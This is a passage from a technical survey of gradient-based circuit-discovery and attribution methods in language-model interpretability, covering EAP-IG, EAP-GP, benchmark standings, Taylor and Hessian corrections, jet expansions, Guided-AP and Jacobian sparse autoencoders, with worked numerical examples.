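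EAP-IG loses completeness in exchange for speed. Internal activations generally don't change linearly as the embeddings move in a straight line. Suppose an activation u equals t² when the input is a fraction t of the way along its path, and M = u². Over the path, u changes by 1 and the gradient 2u averages ⅔, so EAP-IG estimates an effect of ⅔ when the true effect is 1. Moving u linearly from 0 to 1 would give the correct value of 1. The rest of the model also changes with the input, so the gradients are computed in a different context than when only one component is patched.

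#### More faithful circuits

Hanna and colleagues tested the faithfulness of the method's circuits in GPT-2 small on six tasks, comparing EAP-IG with plain edge attribution patching (EAP) and exact patching. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the gap in M between the clean and corrupted runs that remains when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted activation.

EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on all six tasks. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits scored zero until they contained 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, where Nanda had found linear estimates to be poor. EAP-IG scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP on naming the country of a capital city, and about 0.1 higher for small circuits on the "greater than" task. On indirect object identification, however, both methods levelled off at 0.6 with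 the logit difference as M, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG found better circuits than EAP, although its estimates weren't consistently more accurate. Its error was usually slightly smaller, but the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves. The correlation between its scores and the exact effects was above 0.8 on every task and higher than EAP's, yet EAP ranked the full set of edges better. EAP-IG's ranking was better only among roughly the first 50 edges, which matter most for a circuit.

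The experiments also show that overlap with a known circuit is an unreliable way to judge a new one. The smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of the components in the manually identified circuit for indirect objects had a faithfulness of 0%. On the "greater than" task, the equivalent EAP circuit had a faithfulness of 51%.

#### How much the path matters

Hanna and colleagues found that three integration steps gave nearly the same faithfulness as 50 in the tasks they checked. They suggest that selecting edges doesn't require an accurate integral, and that two similar prompts are closer together than an image and a black baseline.

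They also tried integrating the activations layer by layer, as Marks and colleagues do, which gave similar circuits but took more compute. Another variant averaged just two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG did better than this variant on only one task, subject–verb agreement. The average of the endpoints can be a very inaccurate estimate of the integral. In the sigmoid example, it gives 0.43 when the true value is 0.88. But it gives a substantial score to any edge with a steep slope at either end, which may be most of what circuit selection requires.

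### EAP-GP and flat regions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that the straight path spends too many of its steps in flat regions. For an edge they plotted on the indirect object task, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. Their method bends the path to avoid such regions. It starts at the clean activation γ and repeats the update

γ ← γ − h/‖h‖

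where h is the gradient, with respect to γ, of the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation. Each step has length 1 and follows the direction that brings the output closer to the corrupted one fastest. The method averages the gradients of M at these points and multiplies the average by the change in activation, as EAP-IG does.

The following results are for circuits with 2.5% of the edges in GPT-2 small. Both path methods used five steps.

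| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object | Faithfulness, greater than | Time, indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The gain of nearly 18 percentage points on indirect objects brings the method close to the level that exact patching reached in Hanna and colleagues' experiment, but the method needs almost five times the computing time of EAP-IG. The differences were small on the "greater than" and gender bias tasks, where the other methods already did well.

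The explanation in terms of saturation is less convincing. A flat stretch of the path doesn't cause an error in integrated gradients, because M doesn't change there. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x), half of the path from 0 to 2 is flat, and leaving it out would give an average slope of 1 and an attribution of 2 instead of the correct 1. Completeness also doesn't hold for EAP-GP, because it multiplies its average by the straight-line change δ although its path is curved, and its fixed-length steps may not end at the corrupted activation. The evidence supports EAP-GP as a way to choose edges, and it may work because it gives more weight to edges that matter somewhere between the two prompts. Faithfulness sometimes fell with more than five steps, which the paper attributes partly to unstable gradient directions near the corrupted input.

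### Standings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduced the benchmark that Edin and colleagues used to evaluate GIM. Its circuit track covers indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and the benchmark includes only tasks on which a model has at least 75% accuracy. Researchers upload circuits or edge scores, and the organisers evaluate them on private test data. The private sentences for the indirect-object task contain names that don't appear in the public data.

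Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition on this benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. The table gives the performance ratio, where higher is better, followed by the model distance, where lower is better:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
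|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, moving the input | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, moving activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / – | 1.21 / – | 0.85 / – |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Bootstrapped edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

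Moving the input gave a higher performance ratio than EAP in all 11 combinations of task and model. The model distance improved in four, worsened in three and stayed the same in the other four. As with GIM, the clear gain is in finding edges that favour the right answer.

The best submissions kept integrated gradients and changed the steps before or after it. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a hybrid ensemble that averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning. Edge pruning learns which edges to keep, starting here from EAP-IG scores. The other leading team resampled the training data, discarded edges whose EAP-IG scores kept changing sign, and then controlled the share of positive edges in the circuit. This worked well in most cases but failed on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where the model distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG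 alone.

These standings date from November 2025 and omit some strong methods, such as GIM, which had a higher performance ratio than the ensemble on indirect objects in Qwen-2.5. Scores from different publications also may not be comparable. For the harder science questions in Llama-3.1, *MIB* reports a performance ratio of 0.31 for EAP-IG, while Arad and colleagues report 0.98.

### Stability of the circuits

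A benchmark score describes one circuit per task, but a different sample of prompts may produce a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in EAP-IG circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, repeated the whole search on each and compared the resulting circuits.

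Méloux and colleagues measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 across the resampled datasets. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their edges. The index was 0.79 for new datasets from the same generator and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

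Changing the method had a larger effect in some cases. On the "greater than" task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, EAP-IG with the median score over prompts produced a circuit of 10 edges. Only three of these were among the 28 edges of the reference circuit, which came from another setting of the same method. Both circuits disagreed with the full model's prediction on about 20% of prompts, so neither was preferable for its faithfulness. On indirect objects, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and most disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. These circuits captured little of the mechanism, and with so few edges, a handful of changes can remove most of the overlap between circuits.

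Part of the variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for every edge and found that their standard deviation across prompts was often about half their mean. The standard deviation of EAP scores often exceeded their mean. This comparison covers plain EAP, so it doesn't show how much noise the averaged gradients of EAP-IG add. Averaging scores over prompts also reduces the effect of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. Edges with scores well above the cutoff should then still be selected after resampling, but those near it can easily drop out.

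## Second derivatives and exact measurements as corrections

Integrated gradients improves on the first-order estimate by taking gradients at several points between a and a + δ. A second derivative at a can do some of the same work. Adding the quadratic term of the Taylor series gives the corrected estimate

Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The remaining error shrinks with the cube of the step instead of its square.

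### The Hessian-vector product

Zhang and Wang compute the quadratic term without building the Hessian:

1. Backpropagate from M to get the gradient g = ∇M, and keep the record of this calculation so that the program can differentiate it too.
2. Take the dot product g·δ, which is a single number, treating δ as a constant.
3. Backpropagate from g·δ to the activation. The result is the vector Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ and halve it.

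The third step works because entry i of the new gradient is Σⱼ δⱼ ∂²M/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ, which is row i of H times δ. For ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at (2, 5) and a step of 1 in both inputs, g·δ is 1/x₁ + x₂ + x₁ − cos x₂. Its derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 0.75 and 0.041. The quadratic term is half their sum, 0.396, which matches the value computed from the full Hessian.

The second-derivative correction helps little when the step starts in a flat region. For the attention weight whose relative score rises from −6 to +2, it changes the estimated increase in the weight from 0.02 to only 0.10, while the actual increase is 0.88.

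The second-derivative term can also make a good estimate much worse. If the score rises from −2 to +6, the weight again rises by 0.88, and the slope at −2 predicts 0.84. The curve bends upwards at −2, so adding the second-derivative term raises the estimate to 3.40. Third and higher derivatives wouldn't help in either case. The sigmoid's Taylor series converges only for steps shorter than 6.8 when starting from −6, or 3.7 when starting from −2, so with a step of 8 the estimate eventually gets worse as terms are added.

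### Dividing the step

Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into K equal sub-steps. At each one it computes the gradient and the Hessian-vector product at the current activation, adds the first- and second-order terms for a change of δ/K, and moves the activation by δ/K. The estimate is

Σₖ [∇M(aₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], where aₖ = a + kδ/K and k runs from 0 to K − 1.

Each sub-step leaves an error of at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³). The total error over all K sub-steps is therefore at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), so doubling K divides the bound by four. L₃ must now bound how fast the Hessian changes between any two points on the line, not just between a and another point.

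| Estimated rise in the attention weight | Score from −6 to +2 | Score from −2 to +6 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| One quadratic correction | 0.10 | 3.40 |
| Five sub-steps | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Ten sub-steps | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| True rise | 0.88 | 0.88 |

For the sigmoid, L₃ is ⅛, so the bound is 0.43 with five sub-steps and 0.11 with ten. The actual errors are about a tenth of these bounds.

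Each sub-step needs two backward passes. Integrated gradients with the midpoint rule needs one per point, and with as many points as sub-steps, its leading error is a quarter as large. In the first example, ten midpoint gradients give 0.881, while five sub-steps, which also take ten passes, give 0.920. So in theory, second derivatives are less efficient than midpoint gradients for following a path.

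### Accuracy in language models

A single correction works well for typical components. It reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. For the residual stream in GPT-2 small, the error fell from 42% to 14%. The correction hardly helped for neurons patched after their activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, their error fell only from 6.2% to 6.1%, so most of it can't come from curvature at the base point.

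The components with the largest effects are harder. The next table gives the top-5 error, with integrated gradients computed along each head's own path:

| Task and model | First-order | One correction | Five sub-steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Indirect object, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
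| Indirect object, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Greater than, GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Factual recall, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Factual recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

In Pythia-410M, one correction more than doubles the error on indirect objects, much as in the sigmoid example that starts at −2. Using five sub-steps brings the error back down, but only to four points below that of the uncorrected estimate.

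The multi-step method with five sub-steps and integrated gradients with ten points both take ten backward passes per head. Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between them in seven of nine comparisons. The multi-step method did better in the other two, by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

Some of the remaining error is probably not Taylor error. Integrated gradients along a component's own path must approach Δ as the number of points grows, but in Pythia-410M its error on indirect objects was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. For factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, two quite different methods both have errors of about 41%, within 0.1 percentage points of each other. The estimates and the patching measurements may differ in some other way, such as rounding or the details of the intervention, which adding derivatives would not fix.

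The correction can also improve a circuit. It moves head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 from 27th to 12th place, although the new estimate of 0.404 is well below the true 0.765. The estimated top 20 heads are then the same as the true top 20.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the multi-step method beat both edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on both measures in five of six settings. Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because on the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5 the method's performance ratio was 1.76, while exact edge patching, which it estimates, scored only 1.21 in the benchmark's own results.

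Zhang and Wang's main results leave out the strongest rival corrections, AtP*, which recomputes the softmax, and RelP, which freezes gates and scales, because these two methods work at a different granularity. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M, using their own version of AtP*, one quadratic correction reduced the error for heads to 1.0%, compared with 2.9% for AtP*. For neurons before the activation function, the errors were 11.7% with the quadratic correction and 33.8% with AtP*. Nobody seems to have tested RelP against the quadratic correction.

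### When the correction saves compute

Patching one component exactly takes one forward run. A separate quadratic correction for that component takes a forward run and two backward passes, and still gives an estimate. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches, although they ran the patches in batches and the products one at a time.

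The correction therefore makes sense only if one product serves many components. Zhang and Wang describe such a batch, in which the changes to all components form one long vector δ. The program computes Hδ once and multiplies each component's part of the result by its own change. Component i then gets the correction

½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ_{j≠i} δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

Only the first term concerns patching i alone. The others are interactions with components that a single patch leaves unchanged. For the AND function M = xy, with x and y both going from 0 to 1, the batched correction gives each input ½, even though patching either one alone has no effect.

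It's hard to tell how much this affects the published results. Correcting all of Pythia-410M's components took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for the first-order estimates, which is plausible only if the components were batched. But the high accuracy for single heads looks more like the result of computing a separate product for each head. Zhang and colleagues measured the interactions in Qwen3-8B on the indirect object task. For the median head, the combined size of its interaction terms (the square root of the sum of their squares) was 77 times its own second-order term. They give each component's change a random sign so that the interactions cancel on average over many products, though this makes each product very noisy.

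Zhang and Wang use selective correction, which corrects only the components whose reliability score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, this achieved 97% of the gain with 28% of the compute. A related difficulty is that anyone who has computed the score already has the correction. Selection therefore saves compute only if the scores come from a less demanding calculation, or if the flagged components get a more demanding treatment, such as sub-steps or exact patches. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.3, selective correction removed only 10% to 30% of the median error in three models, whereas correcting every head removed 72% to 90%.

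### Integrated Hessians

Some questions are about the interactions themselves. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduces Integrated Hessians, a method for measuring how much one input's effect on the output depends on another input. It uses integrated gradients to compute the attribution of input i, then applies them again to that attribution to compute how much of it is due to input j.

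The attribution of input i is δᵢ times the average of ∂M/∂aᵢ over the points a + αδ between the baseline a and the input. Differentiating this with respect to a different input j brings out a factor of α, because moving the endpoint moves a point at fraction α only α times as far. The second round of integration then shrinks the whole input towards the baseline by a fraction β, which turns δᵢ into βδᵢ. The interaction is

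Γᵢⱼ = δᵢδⱼ ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ Hᵢⱼ(a + αβδ) dα dβ

If the Hessian is constant, it comes out of the integral, and αβ averages ½ × ½ = ¼. So Γᵢⱼ = ¼ δᵢδⱼHᵢⱼ, whereas a Taylor correction uses a weight of ½.

The missing quarter is in the self-interactions Γᵢᵢ, where the product rule adds a first-order term, δᵢ times the average of ∂M/∂aᵢ over the points a + αβδ. For a quadratic function, this derivative equals its value at the baseline plus αβ(Hδ)ᵢ, so the first-order terms sum to ∇M·δ + ¼ δᵀHδ over all inputs. Adding the Hessian terms gives ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ, which is exactly the change in output. Janizek and colleagues prove that the interactions sum to the change in output for any sufficiently smooth function.

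Zhang and Wang compared their multi-step method with a correction that uses the Hessian term with its ¼ weight, and found the Hessian correction less accurate in all nine comparisons. On indirect objects in GPT-2, the Hessian correction reduced the error by a little under half, from 18.1% to 10.2%, as expected from a correction that includes only half of the quadratic term. This result is not evidence against Integrated Hessians as a measure of interaction.

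The usefulness of Integrated Hessians is clearest for exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and can be written as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. At (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 0 to both inputs, the same as if both were off. Integrated Hessians gives each input a self-interaction of +½ and each of the two cross terms −½, which shows that each input's attribution is 0 because its effects cancel.

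The division between main effects and interactions is still partly a convention. For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (2, 5), the two main effects and the two interaction terms are each 2.5. Half of the output of 10 therefore counts as main effects, although changing either input has no effect while the other is zero.

The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without retraining the network. A closer match to the ReLU requires more integration points, but the researchers usually needed fewer than 300, and often about 50.

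For the sentence "this movie was not bad", Integrated Hessians gave a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in a transformer that classified the sentence as positive. In a simpler convolutional network that classified it as negative, the interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In a simulated task with known interactions, removing the pairs that Integrated Hessians ranked highest reduced the model's performance faster than removing the pairs chosen by any other method except a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which takes far more compute.

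### Jet expansions

Taylor polynomials can also divide a whole network into paths. In a residual network whose blocks are all linear, this needs no approximation. Two blocks that add A₁x and A₂x to the stream give

(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

The four terms are the paths through neither block, only the first, only the second, or both. With L blocks there are 2ᴸ paths, or about 17 million for the 24 attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. A nonlinear block prevents this expansion into paths, because its output for a sum of two inputs isn't the sum of its outputs for each.

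Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, approximate the missing separation. The k-jet of a function at a point is its Taylor polynomial of order k there, treated as a new function. If a block γ receives x₁ + x₂, they build one polynomial around x₁ and another around x₂, evaluate both at x₁ + x₂, and take a weighted average:

γ(x₁ + x₂) = w₁ Jᵏγ(x₁) + w₂ Jᵏγ(x₂) + remainder

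The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Repeating this at every block, and at the final normalisation and unembedding, produces a set of paths from input to output and one overall remainder.

For example, let γ(x) = x², x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, so the true output at x₁ + x₂ = 3 is 9. The tangents at 1 and 2 give 5 and 8 there. Weighting them equally gives 6.5 and leaves a remainder of 2.5. Putting all the weight on the second tangent leaves a remainder of 1, so the decomposition depends on the weights as well as the network.

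Chen and colleagues prove that first-order expansions can be exact for ReLU networks, but the weights on the expansions have to depend on the input. For example, all the weight must go on the tangent at 3 for ReLU(3 − 2) and on the tangent at −3 for ReLU(2 − 3). Choosing the right tangent requires knowing whether the sum is positive, which is most of what the ReLU computes.

The paths and the remainder always sum to the model's output, because the remainder is defined as the difference between the output and the sum of the paths. The remainder generally doesn't vanish as the order of the expansion rises, so its size has to be checked by experiment. Chen and colleagues describe the expansions as ways of rewriting a computation rather than as strict approximations.

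One special case is the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see which token scores highest. This is a zeroth-order jet because it uses a value and no slope. The first-order version adds the slope at the earlier layer times the change in the stream from there to the end. Chen and colleagues found that this version gave more meaningful tokens in GPT-Neo-2.7B and logits closer to the model's own. The closer logits follow partly from the method, because the added term contains the final residual stream.

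Zeroth-order paths that skip attention depend only on the current token, so Chen and colleagues could evaluate them for the whole vocabulary without any text. In OLMo-7B, the path through the ninth MLP favoured the ending "'t", and removing that MLP lowered the corresponding logit by 9.7. The evidence for attention heads is weaker. In an earlier version of the work, *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed four heads whose roles they had identified this way, and the logits fell by only 0.0001 to 0.16.

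They also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version. The chat model scored 0 on a toxicity benchmark, down from 21.25, but the total probability of toxic word pairs along the short paths fell only from 0.0345 to 0.0338. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning hides toxic knowledge instead of erasing it. Strong prompts still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original model. The word pairs alone are weaker evidence, since fine-tuning could change the model mainly along the paths that this measure leaves out.

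### Learning the error from exact patches

Guided-AP, a method by Zhang and colleagues, uses a few exact patches instead of second derivatives. Each exact patch gives the true effect of one component and the error in that component's estimate. If the estimates for other components have similar errors, the measured errors can be used to correct those estimates too.

#### Within one prompt

On a single prompt, Guided-AP relies on the shared sign of many components' errors. It uses 256 exact patches per layer as follows:

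1. Rank the components by the size of Δ̂ and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch 64 components exactly, eight drawn at random from each group, and take the median of their errors.
3. Patch the remaining 192 components exactly, choosing those with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error to the estimate of every component not yet patched.

The median matters because a few components have very large errors. If five measured errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.20, so correcting by the mean would make most of the estimates worse. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of task and model.

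Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. They compared it with a baseline that used the same amount of time to run exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. The method's mean error was 17% lower than the baseline's on indirect objects, 26% lower on factual recall and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

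A separate comparison on Gemma included the derivative methods, each applied to 256 neurons per layer. The error is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute effects, and the times are per layer:

| Method | Indirect object | Factual recall | Time, indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 0.3 s |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 2.6 s |
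| One quadratic correction | 1.32% | 1.76% | 18.7 s |
| Four sub-steps | 1.31% | 1.76% | 132 s |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.31% | 1.76% | 74 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 2.7 s |
| Exact patches of every neuron | 0 | 0 | 125 s |

Running four sub-steps for 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. The total from attribution patching was already within 2% of the true value, so the correction had little room to improve it. Plain exact patching finds nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction matters more for measuring every effect size than for finding the main neurons.

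The gain equals the benefit of the best common shift, minus the loss from estimating that shift from a small sample, minus the error that the 64 sample patches would have removed if used on the largest estimates instead. The method therefore works when the unmeasured errors mostly have the same sign and similar values. On Gemma, the sample median gave 96% to 97% of the best shift's benefit.

The sample must also be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the error on indirect objects in Gemma.

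Part of the shared error may be numerical. Every exact effect is calculated by subtracting the same base-run value of M, so a rounding error in that value shifts all the measured effects equally. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the reference effects with the model's final step in double precision, the gain on Gemma fell from 17% to 10% for indirect objects but only from 26% to 23% for factual recall.

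#### Across prompts

The second setting relies on a component's error tending to recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches of attention heads on 50 calibration prompts. They then averaged each head's estimates over 100 new prompts and added the head's mean error from calibration. They made no exact patches on the new prompts.

On factual recall, this correction cut the error in the estimated average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, although the exact patches covered only 13% and 18% of the heads. Averaging the measured effects directly gave 6 to 15 times more error than using them to correct the estimates.

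For a single head, the correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. If the average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15.

The calibration can break this condition, because it patches heads on the prompts where their estimates are largest, and their errors there may not be typical. This probably explains why the correction raised the error by 52% on indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B. The correction brought no clear gain on subject–verb agreement in either model.

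The calibration patches can also help decide which heads to patch exactly on later prompts. The choice depends on the size of a head's error, not its sign. A head whose error alternates between +1 and −1 needs no average correction, but each of its estimates is off by 1. With 16 patches per prompt and calibration spread over 10,000 prompts, choosing heads this way reduced the error on indirect objects by 12% in Qwen3-8B compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates, but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. On factual recall it was worse in both models, because the heads with the largest estimates already had the largest errors.

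Where correcting the averages helped, Zhang and colleagues project that calibration becomes worthwhile after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates exactly was a better use of compute in every setting.

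## Sparse decompositions trained on Jacobians

Attribution patching and its corrections estimate the effects of units that a researcher has already chosen, such as heads, neurons or autoencoder latents. Derivatives can also help to choose the units. Ideally, each output would depend on only a few inputs, because a person can follow a calculation with five inputs but not one with 32,000. A Jacobian with few large entries suggests few dependencies, and training can push the remaining entries towards zero.

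### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder encodes an activation x into latents s and decodes them into a reconstruction x̂. The TopK version keeps the k largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. If we train one autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, both sets of latents are sparse, but each output latent may still depend on every active input latent.

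Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the two together to make these dependencies sparse as well. They define a function from input latents to output latents:

f_s = encode_y ∘ MLP ∘ decode_x ∘ TopK

Reading from right to left, the function keeps the k largest input latents, rebuilds the MLP's input from them, runs the MLP and encodes the result. The original MLP stays in place, whereas a transcoder replaces it. If J is the Jacobian of f_s, the training loss is

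MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the two reconstructions, and λ sets the weight of the third. The sum of absolute values is an L1 penalty. It pushes small entries towards zero as hard as large ones, while a penalty on squares would hardly affect the small ones. With λ = 0, the method trains two ordinary autoencoders.

#### From a trillion entries to a thousand per token

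A typical training batch has about 1,000 tokens, and each autoencoder may have 32,000 latents. The full Jacobians for one batch would contain 1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 entries, or about a trillion. But with k = 32, only 32 latents in each autoencoder are active at any token, which leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries of interest per token.

This is why f_s starts with TopK. The input latents already have at most k nonzero values, so applying TopK again doesn't change them, but it makes the derivative with respect to every inactive latent zero. The TopK in the output encoder makes the derivatives of the inactive output latents zero too.

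Farnik and colleagues also avoid backpropagation for these entries by writing out the chain rule. In a GPT-2-style MLP, the entry for an active pair is a sum over the neurons:

Jᵢⱼ = Σₗ (eᵢ·wₗ) φ′(zₗ) (rₗ·dⱼ)

Here dⱼ is the direction of input latent j, and eᵢ holds the encoder weights of output latent i. The vectors rₗ and wₗ hold the input and output weights of neuron l, and zₗ is the input to its activation function φ. For a given pair of latents, only the slopes φ′(zₗ) vary with the text. Three matrix multiplications give all 1,024 entries.

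On Pythia-70M, training a Jacobian pair took 72 minutes and training one ordinary autoencoder took 33. The pair therefore takes about 9% longer to train than two ordinary autoencoders.

#### Sparsity and reconstruction

Most of the main results come from layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries. With λ around 0.5, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those of ordinary autoencoders. An automated test, in which a language model judges whether a written explanation of a latent fits the text that activates it, gave similar scores for both kinds of autoencoder.

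Reconstruction got worse at higher values of λ, almost entirely in the output autoencoder. Farnik and colleagues do not determine why. One possibility is that the output encoder can reduce the penalty by shrinking its weights eᵢ, which makes every output latent too small. The input autoencoder cannot reduce the penalty this way, because training keeps each of its decoder directions dⱼ at length 1.

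Shrinkage could also explain the main result, since an L1 penalty falls when every entry gets smaller. Suppose a row of the Jacobian is (8, 2, 2, 2, 2). Halving every entry reduces the L1 sum from 16 to 8, and so does setting the four small entries to zero. The largest entry falls to 4 in the first case but stays at 8 in the second. Farnik and colleagues compared several norms of this kind and found mostly the second pattern, with slight shrinkage.

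A Jacobian entry can also be small because large contributions from different neurons cancel, as paths can in attribution patching. The penalty treats such an entry like a missing connection, although a larger change in the latent could move one of the neurons into a flat region of its activation function and end the cancellation.

As a control, Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on transformers with randomly reinitialised weights. With either kind of autoencoder, the Jacobians were sparser in the trained models than in the random ones, and the penalty also produced a larger relative improvement in the trained models. The method therefore detects something that the models learned. Automated interpretability scores are weaker evidence of this, because ordinary autoencoders score about the same on random transformers as on trained ones. Like the randomisation tests for saliency maps,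 however, this control doesn't show that the individual slopes are accurate.

The largest entries link latents with related meanings. One pair in Pythia-410M has a slope of about 0.4, and both latents are active on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before "'t". It isn't obvious what the MLP computes here, since it could simply be passing the information on. Farnik and colleagues find such pairs subtle to interpret and leave the question for later work.

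### Small slopes and real dependence

A slope of zero between two latents doesn't prove they are independent, because the function may be flat only at the current point. The method therefore relies on f_s being close to linear.

To test this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from one active input latent, kept the others fixed and measured the change in one active output latent. Subtracting 1 is a substantial change, since the median value of an active input latent was 2.5. The size of the slope nearly equalled the size of the change in 97.7% of 10 million pairs. They also plotted output latents against input latents over a wider range, usually from 0 to 5. Of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU and 2% had some other shape. The share of straight lines was higher than with ordinary autoencoders.

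A JumpReLU is zero up to a threshold, where it jumps to a positive value and then continues as a straight line. Most of the failed predictions came from curves of this shape where the input latent started just above the threshold. The slope there was close to zero, but subtracting 1 from the input latent took it below the threshold, and the output latent dropped to zero.

TopK must cause these jumps, because every other step in f_s is continuous. Suppose the smallest of the 32 active output latents has a value of 0.80, and the largest inactive candidate has 0.79. If the slope is 0.02, subtracting 1 from the input latent lowers the active latent to 0.78. The candidate then replaces it in the top 32, so TopK sets the first latent to 0 instead of 0.78. The MLP's output has hardly changed, so the jump reflects the autoencoder more than the model, but it is still a problem for anyone who uses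 the latents to describe the computation.

The 97.7% accuracy is also easier to reach than it seems. Most slopes in a sparse Jacobian are close to zero, and if most changes are too, the prediction is automatically correct for these pairs. The accuracy for pairs with a large change would be more informative. At 1,024 pairs per token, a failure rate of 2.3% is about 24 pairs. If only a few dozen pairs have large slopes, the Jacobian could miss a considerable share of the dependencies.

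The small size of the intervention also helps explain the good result. If all 32 active latents had the median value and their directions were perpendicular, the reconstructed input would have a length of about 14, not counting the decoder's constant term. Subtracting 1 from one latent would then move the input by only 7% of that length. The function f_s also omits attention and normalisation, which cause many of the worst errors in other linear estimates.

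Two kinds of change fall outside the test:

- **Inactive latents.** Their slopes are zero by construction, so the Jacobian gives no information about what would happen if one became active. Exchanging activations between two prompts usually turns some latents on and others off.
- **Joint changes.** The AND function x₁x₂ would pass this test perfectly, although its slopes give the wrong prediction when both inputs change.

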